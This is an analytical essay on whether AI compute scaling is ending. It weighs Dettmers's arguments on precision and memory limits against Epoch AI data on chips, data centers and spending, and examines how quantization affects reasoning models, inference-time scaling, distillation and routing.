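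The news site The Decoder used Dettmers's phrase, a "perfect storm" for the end of scale, in its headline about the study by Kumar and colleagues. It quoted him calling the study "the most important paper in a long time". He said that many efficiency researchers had suspected such a limit but lacked hard evidence. The remaining ways to gain efficiency, he said, were larger data centers, specialized models and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one.

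The Decoder also reported that 8-bit training was reaching its limits, especially in large models such as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. But the study's constants imply that larger models trained on the same number of tokens should use fewer bits.

In December 2025, Dettmers made a broader case in an essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at almost any task.) The essay's main point about hardware is that moving data limits chips more than multiplying does. For example, a processor's larger caches (its built-in memories) are slower than its smaller ones, though they use the same technology, because the data has further to travel. Smaller transistors have made arithmetic much more efficient but have helped less with memory, which now fills almost all of a chip's area. Dettmers writes that a manufacturer could easily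 build a chip capable of 10 exaflops, or 10¹⁹ operations a second, but the memory couldn't supply numbers fast enough.

He concludes that GPUs reached their best performance per dollar around 2018 and that one-off features have supplied the gains since then. His list has six:

- 16-bit precision
- Tensor Cores, which are circuits that multiply small blocks of a matrix at once
- high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor
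- dedicated hardware for moving blocks of data
- 8-bit precision
- 4-bit precision

He expects improvements in how chips work together in a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027, and scaling to continue for "maybe one, maybe two more years".

Unlike the 2024 thread, the essay counts 4-bit precision as a gain that has already happened, and it puts the end of scaling between late 2026 and late 2027 instead of in late 2026. Only three of the six features reduce the number of bits, so even on this list lower precision is one of several sources of speed.

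Dettmers accepts that larger models keep getting better, but he objects to the cost, since each equal improvement takes several times as much compute as the one before. He argues that while GPUs were improving exponentially, developers could pay for this with roughly linear spending, but now spending has to grow exponentially.

Spending on training was already growing exponentially. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that since 2020, the training compute of leading language models has grown 5 times a year, while training costs have grown 3.5 times a year. If both figures describe the same period, compute per dollar grew only about 1.4 times a year, and the rest of the growth in compute came from higher spending.

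### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who leads research on GPU software at Together AI, published a reply the same month. Together AI sells computing power, so it has a commercial interest in the view that more compute will improve models. Its *Research POV* (2025) summarizes Fu's three arguments. Large training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often used only about 20 percent of their chips' arithmetic capacity. Developers had yet to exploit 4-bit training. Existing models also reflected older hardware, because nobody had yet released a model trained on a cluster of more than 100,000 of the newest chips.

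Raising utilization from 20 to 40 percent would double the compute from the same chips, as halving the number of bits usually does. But across the 22 models for which Epoch AI had estimates, utilization rose by a factor of only about 1.1 a year, and at that rate doubling it would take about seven years.

Low utilization can also support Dettmers's point about memory. Suppose a chip spends 20 percent of a training run calculating at full speed and 80 percent waiting for data. Doubling the speed of its arithmetic would shorten the run by only 10 percent. Halving the bits in every number would also halve the data to move, and could shorten the run by as much as half. The actual gain from 4-bit pretraining is smaller, because it keeps the weight gradients and many other values in higher precision.

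### Where the growth in compute comes from

Epoch AI broke down the growth in training compute since 2018 for the largest models of each period. The shares in the last column compare the growth rates on a logarithmic scale, because the three sources multiply one another:

| Source | Growth per year | Likely range | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50 to 1.91× | 40% |
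| Length of training runs | 1.53× | 1.37 to 1.71× | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36 to 1.48× | 27% |

Total training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, slightly more than the product of the three, partly because some models lack data on one or more of them. Epoch AI left utilization out of the breakdown because it had few estimates, but calculated that utilization would account for about 7 percent.

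The table has no separate row for lower precision. Its contribution is counted as speed per chip if Epoch AI rated each chip at the precision used in training, or as higher utilization if it rated all chips at one fixed precision. In either case, lower precision supplied at most about a quarter of the growth, and that much only if chips improved in no other way.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the largest AI computing clusters grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, with a factor of 1.6 from more chips and another 1.6 from faster ones. The study measured every cluster at 16 bits, so none of that growth came from lower precision.

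### What a lost halving would cost

Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's peak speed, or triples it in the step from 8 to 4 bits on NVIDIA's GB300. A developer gets this gain once. If it never came, the developer could reach the same compute later by waiting for other growth to make up the difference. At a growth rate of g per year, replacing a factor of two takes ln 2 / ln g years:

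| Measure of growth | Rate per year | Delay for a factor of 2 | Delay for a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5× | 5 months | 8 months |
| Largest single data center | 3.3× | 7 months | 11 months |
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | 14 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 21 months | 33 months |

The third row uses a finding Epoch AI published in October 2026. Chip sales, measured by computing power, have doubled about every nine months since 2024, which is slower than the roughly sixfold annual growth in 2023. At the current pace, losing one ordinary halving of precision would delay compute growth by about nine months. The last row applies if budgets stop growing and developers rely on cheaper chips alone.

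Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* rates every chip by its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, because major developers now widely use 8-bit formats for inference and training. Its estimate of sales growth therefore includes no gain from 4-bit arithmetic. It probably includes little gain from the earlier move to 8 bits either, because the H100, NVIDIA's main AI chip in 2023 and 2024, already supported 8-bit arithmetic.

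Any gain from 4 bits would come on top of that trend, and much of the hardware for it is already in use. By the time Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, NVIDIA's B300, the chip in its GB300 systems, made up most of the AI computing capacity the company sold.

A permanent end to reductions in precision would cause a one-time delay and also lower the growth rate of pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) found that both common 16-bit formats were used in half of new models about three years after their introduction and became the default within five. If developers halved the number of bits every four years, this would multiply compute by 2^(1/4), or 1.19, each year. Without these reductions, growth of 5 times a year would fall to 4.2 times, and the doubling time would rise from 5.2 months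 to 5.8.

One halving every four years is a generous assumption, because the same study projected that 8-bit training would become standard only around 2028, roughly a decade after 16-bit training spread.

Dettmers is right that these gains are finite. Going from 8 bits to 1 bit takes only three halvings, which would give a speedup of 8 times if each doubles the speed. Even if models could train in 1 bit with no loss of quality, that speedup would equal only about 27 months of growth in chip sales.

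### Two years after the prediction

The prediction about 4-bit training has already proved wrong. IFP, a US think tank, wrote that some developers might use the low-precision features of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in 2026, but that there was no evidence yet of anyone doing so at scale. NVIDIA has since used them at scale to train Nemotron 3 Ultra.

Data centers also kept growing. When Dettmers made the prediction, the largest AI data center had the computing power of about 100,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. By November 2026, the largest was Colossus 2, which Epoch AI estimated had the power of 1.5 million H100s. That is 15 times as much in two years, again measured at 8 bits.

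Epoch AI expects no data center to be much larger than Colossus 2, the current record holder, until the second half of 2027. It expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which would return growth to its earlier trend. Construction schedules, not a lack of new number formats, would cause the pause in 2027, though someone watching only the largest site could mistake it for the end of scaling that Dettmers predicted.

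Total capacity matters too, since a developer can spread its work over several sites. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. Raising their combined share from a quarter to a half would double their compute, as halving the number of bits usually does, even if the world's supply did not grow.

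Chips have also kept improving. Epoch AI found that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 percent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. To remove the effect of precision, Epoch multiplied each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each value, so a chip that is twice as fast only because its numbers are half as long shows no gain.

Performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. Dettmers made his 2024 prediction just after the slow period, and the faster growth was well under way by the time of his December 2025 essay.

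The longer comparison is less clear-cut. Epoch AI calculates that a GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as NVIDIA's P100 did in 2016 but delivers about 200 times the performance, or 37 times as much per dollar. Part of that gain came from Tensor Cores, which the P100 lacked and which Dettmers counts as a one-off feature. Part may also come from the GB300's unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic. If Epoch AI used the 4-bit speed, the GB300 would deliver about 25 times as much performance per dollar at 8 bits.

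Other companies' chips show similar progress. Google buys its AI chips, called TPUs, through the manufacturer Broadcom. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that the total computing power of those shipments doubled. The average TPU shipped was therefore about 20 percent more powerful.

There is much less evidence about pretraining itself. In mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. xAI had released that model in July 2025. At a growth rate of 5 times a year, the largest run would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOPs by mid-2026. Either no developer had trained a model with that much compute, or none had revealed enough for an estimate.

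Open models don't fill the gap. The 6ND rule, with only the active parameters counted, gives these amounts of pretraining compute:

| Model | Year | Pretraining compute, in FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1 × 10²⁵ |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2026 | 7 × 10²⁴ |

The three newer models used less pretraining compute than Meta's 2024 model. All three are mixture-of-experts models, so the decrease reflects a change of design at least as much as a limit on compute.

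The hardware for much larger runs exists. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. At 20 percent utilization, the 1.5 million H100-equivalents in Colossus 2 would complete about 5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, ten times the estimate for Grok 4. This wouldn't require 4-bit arithmetic or better software, but it isn't certain that a developer could use all of Colossus 2 as a single cluster.

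### Money, time, power and data

Training runs can't keep getting longer at the current rate, because a developer that waits can start with better chips and methods. Suppose hardware and software progress together multiply the value of each day of training by g per year. A run that lasts T years has to start T years before its release date, with the technology of that time, so its value is proportional to

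T · g^(-T)

This is largest when T = 1/ln g. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms contribute a factor of 3 a year and cheaper hardware a factor of 1.35, so g is about 4.05 and the best length is 8.6 months. The length of runs has been growing by a factor of 1.4 a year and should reach 8.6 months around May 2027, give or take about two years.

If hardware stopped improving, as Dettmers expects, waiting would bring less benefit. With g at 3, the best run length rises to about 11 months, so longer runs would make up for a small part of the lost progress.

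The larger risk is that budgets stop growing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that combined capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, the companies would have to borrow, raise money or draw on savings to keep expanding. According to Epoch AI, a site with about 700,000 H100-equivalents has cost about $35 billion. At the same cost per H100-equivalent, a site the size of Hyperion would cost $185 billion.

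The table compares what would happen if each source of growth stopped on its own. The last column uses Hoffmann and colleagues' constants to show how much of the loss that scaling can still remove would disappear in a year:

| What stops growing | Growth in training compute per year | Removable loss eliminated per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0× | 22% |
| Gains from lower precision | 4.2× | 20% |
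| Length of training runs | 3.6× | 18% |
| Spending on training | 1.4× | 5% |

The cases overlap because longer runs also cost more. The row for precision is based on a generous assumption of one halving every four years. Even so, the end of precision gains has the smallest effect.

Power and manufacturing mostly determine how quickly developers can turn money into compute. The largest sites need about a gigawatt, roughly what a million US homes use, and Epoch AI estimates that one takes about two years to build. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the main bottlenecks in making AI chips in 2025 were advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), while factories could produce enough of the processors themselves. This fits Dettmers's emphasis on memory, although his essay was about a physical limit, and more factories can ease a shortage of HBM.

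Training data has grown more slowly than compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in 2026, trained on only 2.2 times as many tokens as Llama 3 did in 2024. If that continues, developers will have to put most of their extra compute into larger models, where quantization is less of a problem.

### Are the returns to pretraining falling?

Pretraining may stop being worthwhile even if compute keeps growing. Under the standard scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute improves models less than the last, and this was true long before developers had little room left to lower precision. A real change in the returns to pretraining would mean that large models performed worse than the law predicts.

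Rising benchmark scores can't show whether that has happened. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Reinforcement learning trains these models to work through a problem at length before they answer. A higher score can therefore come from a better pretrained model, more reinforcement learning on the same model, or more compute spent on each answer.

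For example, NVIDIA built Nemotron 3.5 Super from Nemotron 3 Super, so any improvement in benchmark scores between the two would reflect the later training. An index that tracks scores by release date would record that improvement as progress without distinguishing it from other gains.

The best score on the index among models without this kind of reasoning has risen by only 6 points a year. Comparing these models with reasoning models shows how much reasoning adds, but the 6-point rise doesn't isolate the contribution of pretraining either. It could overstate that contribution, because non-reasoning models also gain from better data and fine-tuning. It could also understate it, because developers now release many of their strongest pretrained models only in reasoning versions.

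Spending is also a poor guide to the growth of pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 and that its compute spending is quadrupling each year. This shows that the company expects compute to pay off, but the total also includes serving customers, reinforcement learning and experiments.

Dettmers argues that small developers such as Moonshot have reached the level of the leading laboratories without their resources, and he preferred Kimi K2 Thinking to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for programming. By the estimates above, pretraining Kimi K2 took less than a hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. If models that differ so much in compute perform about equally well, compute may matter less than the leading laboratories assume.

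But the comparison has the same weakness as the index. Kimi K2 Thinking had further training after pretraining, and it answers with long chains of reasoning. The estimate for Grok 4 covers the whole training run and doesn't separate out pretraining. Moonshot also started later and could use methods that others had already tested. A fair test would compare models pretrained with the same recipe and data but different amounts of compute, before any later training. Leading developers could run this test, but Epoch AI notes that they have been publishing fewer technical details about training.

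## Can compute spent at inference replace more pretraining?

Compute spent at inference can replace some pretraining, mainly on problems whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. On such tests, early reasoning models improved about as much as they would have with ten times more pretraining. On a few other tasks, they gained almost nothing. Using more compute at inference doesn't avoid the problem of quantization, because the more tokens a model writes for each answer, the more the cost of each token matters.

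### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

Inference-time scaling has two main forms. In the first, the model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, in which it can try an approach, check it and start again. In the second, the model attempts the same problem several times and a selection step picks one answer, which it can do by testing the answers with a program, scoring them with a second model, or choosing the most common one. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also describes search, in which software compares unfinished solutions and continues only the promising ones.

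Long reasoning helps mostly after reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own successful solutions. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Toby Ord, 2025) compares a Claude model with its likely successor after such training. The training helped somewhat at the same answer length, but its larger effect was to let the model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens.

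Two studies from mid-2024, shortly before the first reasoning models, showed how much extra inference could improve results. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a coding model repeated attempts at SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems. The model solved 15.9 percent with one attempt and 56 percent with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43 percent with one attempt. If every attempt at every problem had an independent 15.9 percent chance of success, five attempts would have solved 58 percent. The model needed 250 because some problems were far harder for it than others.

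*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a small model that used extra inference compute with a model 14 times larger, at equal total compute. The small model could do better, but only on problems it already solved some of the time.

### How much pretraining does it replace?

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pretraining compute an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model built from it. It does this by fitting a curve to the scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's models. For o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, the estimate was about nine times as much on the GPQA science questions. Estimates for other models and two mathematics tests ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20 percent to training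 compute.

The extra compute is used each time people run the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and turning on extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. Epoch AI attributes about half of the gain to reasoning training and half to longer thinking, while Ord uses the same data to attribute most of it to longer thinking. Their estimates differ because Epoch AI credits training with all of the gain the new model showed without extended thinking, although that model already wrote longer answers, while Ord compares the models at the same output length.

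Ord also cites two earlier estimates that 1,000 times more inference compute is worth about 100 times more training compute. At that rate, replacing a tenfold increase in pretraining takes about 32 times more inference compute. The figures for Claude are similar. It used 20 to 60 times more tokens for a gain worth roughly ten times the pretraining, though part of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

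A developer pretrains a model once but runs inference at every use. Suppose a model uses C units of compute in pretraining and I units in inference over its lifetime. Ten times the pretraining adds 9C, and 32 times the inference adds 31I, so the extra inference uses less compute only if I is less than about 0.3C. The better-trained model would probably also be larger and need more compute to run, but this barely changes the threshold. According to Ord, leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them. At this exchange rate, more pretraining is therefore the better choice for a gain that every user needs on every question. Extra inference makes sense for the small share of questions that are hard and valuable.

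Extra compute at inference helps much less on some tasks. Epoch AI found essentially no gain from reasoning on about a tenth of the benchmarks it compared. It also found little gain on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, and on a test of creative writing. Epoch AI suggests that creative writing is harder to evaluate and therefore harder to train for. GeoBench may depend more on how well a model understands images, and developers have probably put less effort into it than into mathematics. Most benchmarks consist of questions with checkable answers, so they probably overstate how widely reasoning helps.

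Longer reasoning also can't recover a fact that the model never learned, but searching for it in a body of text can. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) reports that, on MMLU, searching pretraining text for relevant passages and voting over several answers together helped as much as at least 11 times more pretraining, though the gain varied by subject.

The benefit of repeated attempts also depends on how an answer is selected from them. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters, using the best strategy for each case, beat one with 405 billion on a set of 500 mathematics problems. The best strategy depended on the model, the scoring model and the difficulty of the problem. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyzes a simplified mathematical model of this selection. In this model, more attempts helped more than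 additional training data when the scoring was good and the task was easy enough, but the advantage shrank as the task became harder.

Reinforcement learning may not keep extending these gains with little additional compute. Ord estimates from OpenAI's published charts that matching the benefit of 100 times more inference takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The early increases added little to total training compute because reinforcement learning began at around 1 percent of pretraining compute. In July 2025, a chart from xAI showed the two at about the same level for Grok 4. From there, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

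Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this estimate comes from slopes through a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. It also notes that a newer reinforcement learning method improved more than twice as fast with compute as an older one, although at a much smaller scale.

### Why quantization still matters

Suppose, in an invented example, that a 16-bit model solves 30 percent of tasks in one attempt. A 4-bit version costs a quarter as much to run and solves 28 percent per attempt. For the price of one 16-bit attempt, it gets four, and at least one of them succeeds with probability

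1 - (1 - 0.28)⁴ = 0.73

If the attempts are independent and a reliable checker finds the right answer, the quantized model solves 73 percent of the tasks. A small quantization loss is then a very good trade for a lower cost per token. The result falls quickly when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Tasks the 4-bit model solves |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Success rate per attempt is 50% on half the tasks and 6% on the others | 58% |
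| The model always solves 28% of tasks and never solves the rest | 28% |
| The checker accepts one wrong answer in ten | 66% |
| The checker accepts half of the wrong answers | 43% |
| No checker, so the software picks an answer at random | 28% |
| The 4-bit model is 2.6 times cheaper, enough for two attempts | 48% |
| The 4-bit model is 1.3 times cheaper, enough for one attempt | 28% |

In the rows with a faulty checker, the software takes the first answer the checker accepts. If the checker accepts one in ten wrong answers, the score cannot exceed 80 percent, however many attempts are made.

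The second and third rows have the same average success rate as the original example, but the failures are correlated because some tasks are harder than others. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* shows that a formula based only on the average never underestimates the benefit of repeated attempts and usually overestimates it. The paper's formula therefore includes the spread of difficulty across tasks.

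The last two rows use measured speeds. Cutting a model's memory to a quarter rarely makes it run four times as fast. In the measurements described earlier, Qwen3-8B generated tokens 2.6 times as fast at 4 bits as at 16. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) measured a speedup of only 1.2 to 1.4 times with common 4-bit software in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*. Attempts that run side by side also share each reading of the weights, so each extra attempt adds less time for the 16-bit model too.

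### How well do quantized models reason?

Four-bit weights do little harm to reasoning, but lower precision can ruin it in small models. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* reports the average scores of four models on five tests of mathematics, science and programming. The models had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the change in points with the best quantization method for each case, which makes the results look slightly better than a developer should expect:

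| Values in few bits | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, activations and KV cache, 8 bits | +1.0 | +0.9 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Weights only, 4 bits | -1.4 | +0.6 | -1.6 | -0.8 |
| Weights only, 3 bits | -10.7 | -4.5 | -2.8 | -3.2 |
| KV cache only, 4 bits | -1.3 | -1.7 | -0.1 | 0.0 |
| KV cache only, 3 bits | -11.0 | -5.0 | -1.9 | -2.2 |
| Weights, activations and KV cache, 4 bits | -10.3 | -10.4 | -4.5 | -2.3 |

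Even so, a large model with low-precision weights did better than a small one with 16-bit weights. At about 14.5 GB, 32-billion-parameter models with 3-bit weights scored around 17 points higher on programming than the 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits.

Accuracy alone misses part of the cost, because a quantized model may write longer answers. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* found no such increase with 4-bit weights, but did find one at 3 bits. Lian and colleagues found some at 4 bits as well. They measured the change in reasoning length for two Qwen3 models over six tests:

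| Method and bits | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding, 4 bits | +43% | +43% |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | +12% | +4% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | +8% | +14% |
| GPTQ, 3 bits | +49% | +19% |
| AWQ, 3 bits | +276% | +33% |

Most of these tests had only 100 questions, so differences of a few percent between methods mean little. But a modest increase in answer length can cancel a modest speed-up. On one set of reasoning problems, the 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds and the 16-bit version 285, although the 4-bit software produced each token faster. On a busy server, longer answers also make other users wait. In a test with 64 requests at a time, when reasoning was 10 percent longer, the slowest tenth of requests took at least 1,400 seconds, up from at least 1,050.

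The extra text that quantized models generate while reasoning is often repetition and doubt. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* reports results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 500 mathematics problems. Quantizing the model to 3 bits with AWQ reduced its accuracy from 85.6 to 47.0 percent and increased its average reasoning length from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. The number of problems on which it reached the right answer and then abandoned it rose from 19 to 139.

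Rounding changed the model's predictions most where the original model's next word was already uncertain. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" are common at those points, while predictions of mathematical symbols hardly changed. Making 50 words like "wait" less probable shortened the reasoning by 12 to 23 percent on average and mostly preserved accuracy.

Better preparation of the quantized model helps more. Lian and colleagues rounded Qwen3-4B to 3 bits with GPTQ, which uses sample text to guide the rounding. The model scored 28 percent and used 30,000 tokens per answer when the sample was Wikipedia text, but scored 65 percent and used 12,000 tokens when it was worked mathematics solutions. Quantization-aware training (QAT) brought it to 68 percent and 9,500 tokens, close to the original model's 73 percent and 8,500.

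### Errors in the stored state

Long reasoning also fills the KV cache. If the cache takes eight times as much memory as the weights, rounding only the weights from 16 bits to 4 cuts total memory by 8 percent. Rounding both cuts it by 75 percent, so most of the savings come from rounding the cache.

Rounding errors in the cache can build up as the answer grows. Muller, Bich and colleagues (2026) explain in *KVarN* that later tokens use the rounded entries of earlier ones, so the new entries are already slightly wrong before the software rounds them. Tests that load a long text all at once and then round it don't show this effect.

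At about 2 bits per value, accuracy depends heavily on the method. Qwen3-4B solved 61 percent of the 2024 AIME problems with a 16-bit cache. When the cache was reduced to 2.3 to 2.4 bits, it solved 40 percent with one older method, 56 percent with another and 60 percent with KVarN, which corrects the size of each token's entries. *Kitty* (2025) reports an average loss of about 13 points on AIME with an ordinary 2-bit cache and answers of up to 32,768 tokens. Keeping an eighth of the channels at 4 bits reduced the loss to 3 or 4 points. The model uses the cache's keys to find earlier tokens, and *ThinKV* (2025) reports that the keys in reasoning passages are the most sensitive part of the cache.

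Some newer models replace part of the cache with a recurrent state, a fixed-size summary that the model updates with every token. Rounding this state is riskier because software rounds and stores it thousands of times. In *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026), an 8-bit state raised one model's prediction loss by only 0.004. But the model solved 34.5 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 59.5 percent when only its KV cache was quantized, to 4 bits. A 6-bit state with error feedback, which corrects for earlier rounding errors, raised the score to 56 percent.

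*STEPQuant* (2026) describes a worse failure, in which a Kimi model with a 4-bit state and uniform rounding wrote about 63,000 tokens per AIME problem, close to the limit of 65,536, and got almost none right. Prediction loss, the measure used in the 2024 laws, can show almost none of the damage to long reasoning.

### How inference demand changes pretraining

Developers who expect to draw many answers from a model have a reason to make it small and train it for longer. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* adds a term for k, the number of attempts, to the usual loss formula:

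L = E + A·N^-α + B·D^-β + G·k^-γ

With a fixed inference budget of C_inf per token, a model with N parameters can make k = C_inf / 2N attempts, so halving the model's size doubles the attempts. The researchers fitted the formula to 106 models with up to 901 million parameters and found that the best ratio of training tokens to parameters was far above 20.

They then trained models to test this. On a task that asks for the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model succeeded 49.9 percent of the time, compared with 27.3 percent for a 455-million-parameter model trained with the same compute. The small model had about 3,100 training tokens per parameter and 27 attempts, and the larger one had about 20 tokens per parameter and two attempts. A model succeeded if any of its attempts was correct, so the comparison assumes a perfect checker. The advantage of small models remained after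 fine-tuning, though the best ratio of training tokens to parameters fell somewhat.

The 2024 laws predict that these models lose the most from quantization. With Kumar and colleagues' exponents, the 37-million-parameter model's quantization loss would be about eight times that of the larger one. Inference-time scaling therefore increases both the demand for overtrained models and the value of quantizing them. QAT or a few extra bits would ease the conflict, but extra bits would use up part of the saving that made the additional attempts possible.

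A stronger base model makes reasoning training more productive, because a model learns little from reinforcement learning on problems it never solves. If the model succeeds 1 percent of the time, 16 attempts have a 15 percent chance of including at least one success. If it succeeds 10 percent of the time, the chance is 81 percent.

*Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) trained base models of five sizes on the same questions, once with short answers and once with reasoning. On open-ended mathematics, reasoning added 5 points for the model with 0.5 billion parameters and 21 points for those with 7 and 14 billion. On open-ended general questions, however, the largest model gained least.

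Developers have already shifted compute away from pretraining when reasoning looked like the better investment. A 2025 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on scaling up post-training of a smaller model. The same analysis predicted that GPT-6 would probably not repeat this pattern, which suggests that the move away from larger training runs was temporary.

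### Distillation and routing

Dettmers also saw room for gains in specialized models and in distillation, which clearly works. In Boizard and colleagues' experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on a larger teacher model's reasoning scored 55 percent on open-ended mathematics, slightly more than a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the same teacher's short answers.

The advantage of reasoning mostly disappeared at equal compute, because the reasoning was 5 to 20 times as long as the short answers. On most tests, training and running a larger model that answered directly was more efficient. Reasoning was competitive only on open-ended tasks, in models with at least 7 billion parameters. However, the training comparison counts only the compute used for fine-tuning, not for pretraining the larger model.

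Distilled models may also be easier to quantize. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* reports that 3-bit weights lowered scores on AIME problems by 10 points for a distilled 32-billion-parameter model and by 15 points for a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning. This comparison covers only two models.

Distillation can't replace pretraining at the frontier, because someone first has to train the larger teacher model. In Boizard and colleagues' experiments, every student model scored below the teacher. On open-ended mathematics, the best student, trained only on mathematics problems, scored 81 percent, compared with the teacher's 92. Distillation mainly makes existing abilities cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year, with distillation as one of several causes. It adds that heavily distilled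 models seem more brittle and may do better on benchmarks than in real use.

Specialized models save compute only if software routes each question to a suitable one. Suppose a small model uses a tenth as much compute as a large one and can handle 80 percent of questions. Perfect routing would cut average compute to 28 percent of what the large model would use on every question. There is good evidence that questions differ enough for routing to work. Snell and colleagues found that adjusting the method and amount of inference compute to the difficulty of each question was more than four times as efficient as taking the best of several attempts. Boizard and colleagues' results suggest sending multiple-choice questions to a model that answers directly. In the NVFP4 tests described earlier, a small quantized model kept nearly all of its ability on easy programming problems but not on hard ones.

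None of these results measures a complete router, which has to predict whether the cheap model will fail on a question. Routing also leaves the hardest questions to the largest model, so it lowers a service's average cost without raising its best possible score.

### How should a forecaster update?

Forecasters who expected powerful AI soon because pretraining kept improving should expect it later if pretraining stops improving. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, a forum post, argues that they should move their forecasts back about as far as they had moved them forward, apart from adjustments for what people have since learned about inference and algorithms. Its evidence that pretraining was stalling was that GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 disappointed people despite using much more compute.

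Commenters raised two good objections. One estimated that GPT-4.5 used only about three times the compute of some of the models people compared it with, while compute is expected to grow more than a thousandfold from 2022 to around 2030. A threefold increase is weak evidence about the effect of growth on that scale. Another pointed out that pretraining only has to produce base models good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into systems that automate AI research, so it doesn't have to keep improving forever.

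How much to revise a forecast also depends on what it was based on. The trend in the best benchmark scores since late 2024 already includes the effect of reasoning, so a forecast extrapolated from it needs less revision than one extrapolated from pretraining loss. The revised forecast should also vary more between fields, because progress can remain fast in mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers, while slowing in work that is hard to judge.

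Inference can replace more pretraining only if the compute spent on each answer keeps growing. At the exchange rate Ord uses, replacing a fivefold annual increase in training compute would take 11 times more inference compute per answer every year. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that inference runs into similar diminishing returns if it merely substitutes for training.

If costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, as Epoch AI estimates, that would offset most of the elevenfold increase. But part of the fall comes from better-trained small models and from distilling stronger ones, and both would slow if pretraining did.

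New abilities would also spread more slowly. When most of the improvement comes from pretraining, a developer can offer it to every user at once. If a new ability takes 30 times as much inference compute, the same chips can run only a thirtieth as many copies, so at first only people with valuable problems would pay for it. Forecasts of what AI can do would then differ more from forecasts of how much work it will do.

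If the number of tokens needed for a fixed score keeps falling, models are getting better at each step rather than raising their scores only by using more tokens at inference. According to Epoch AI, reaching about 27 percent on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. Even with GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months.
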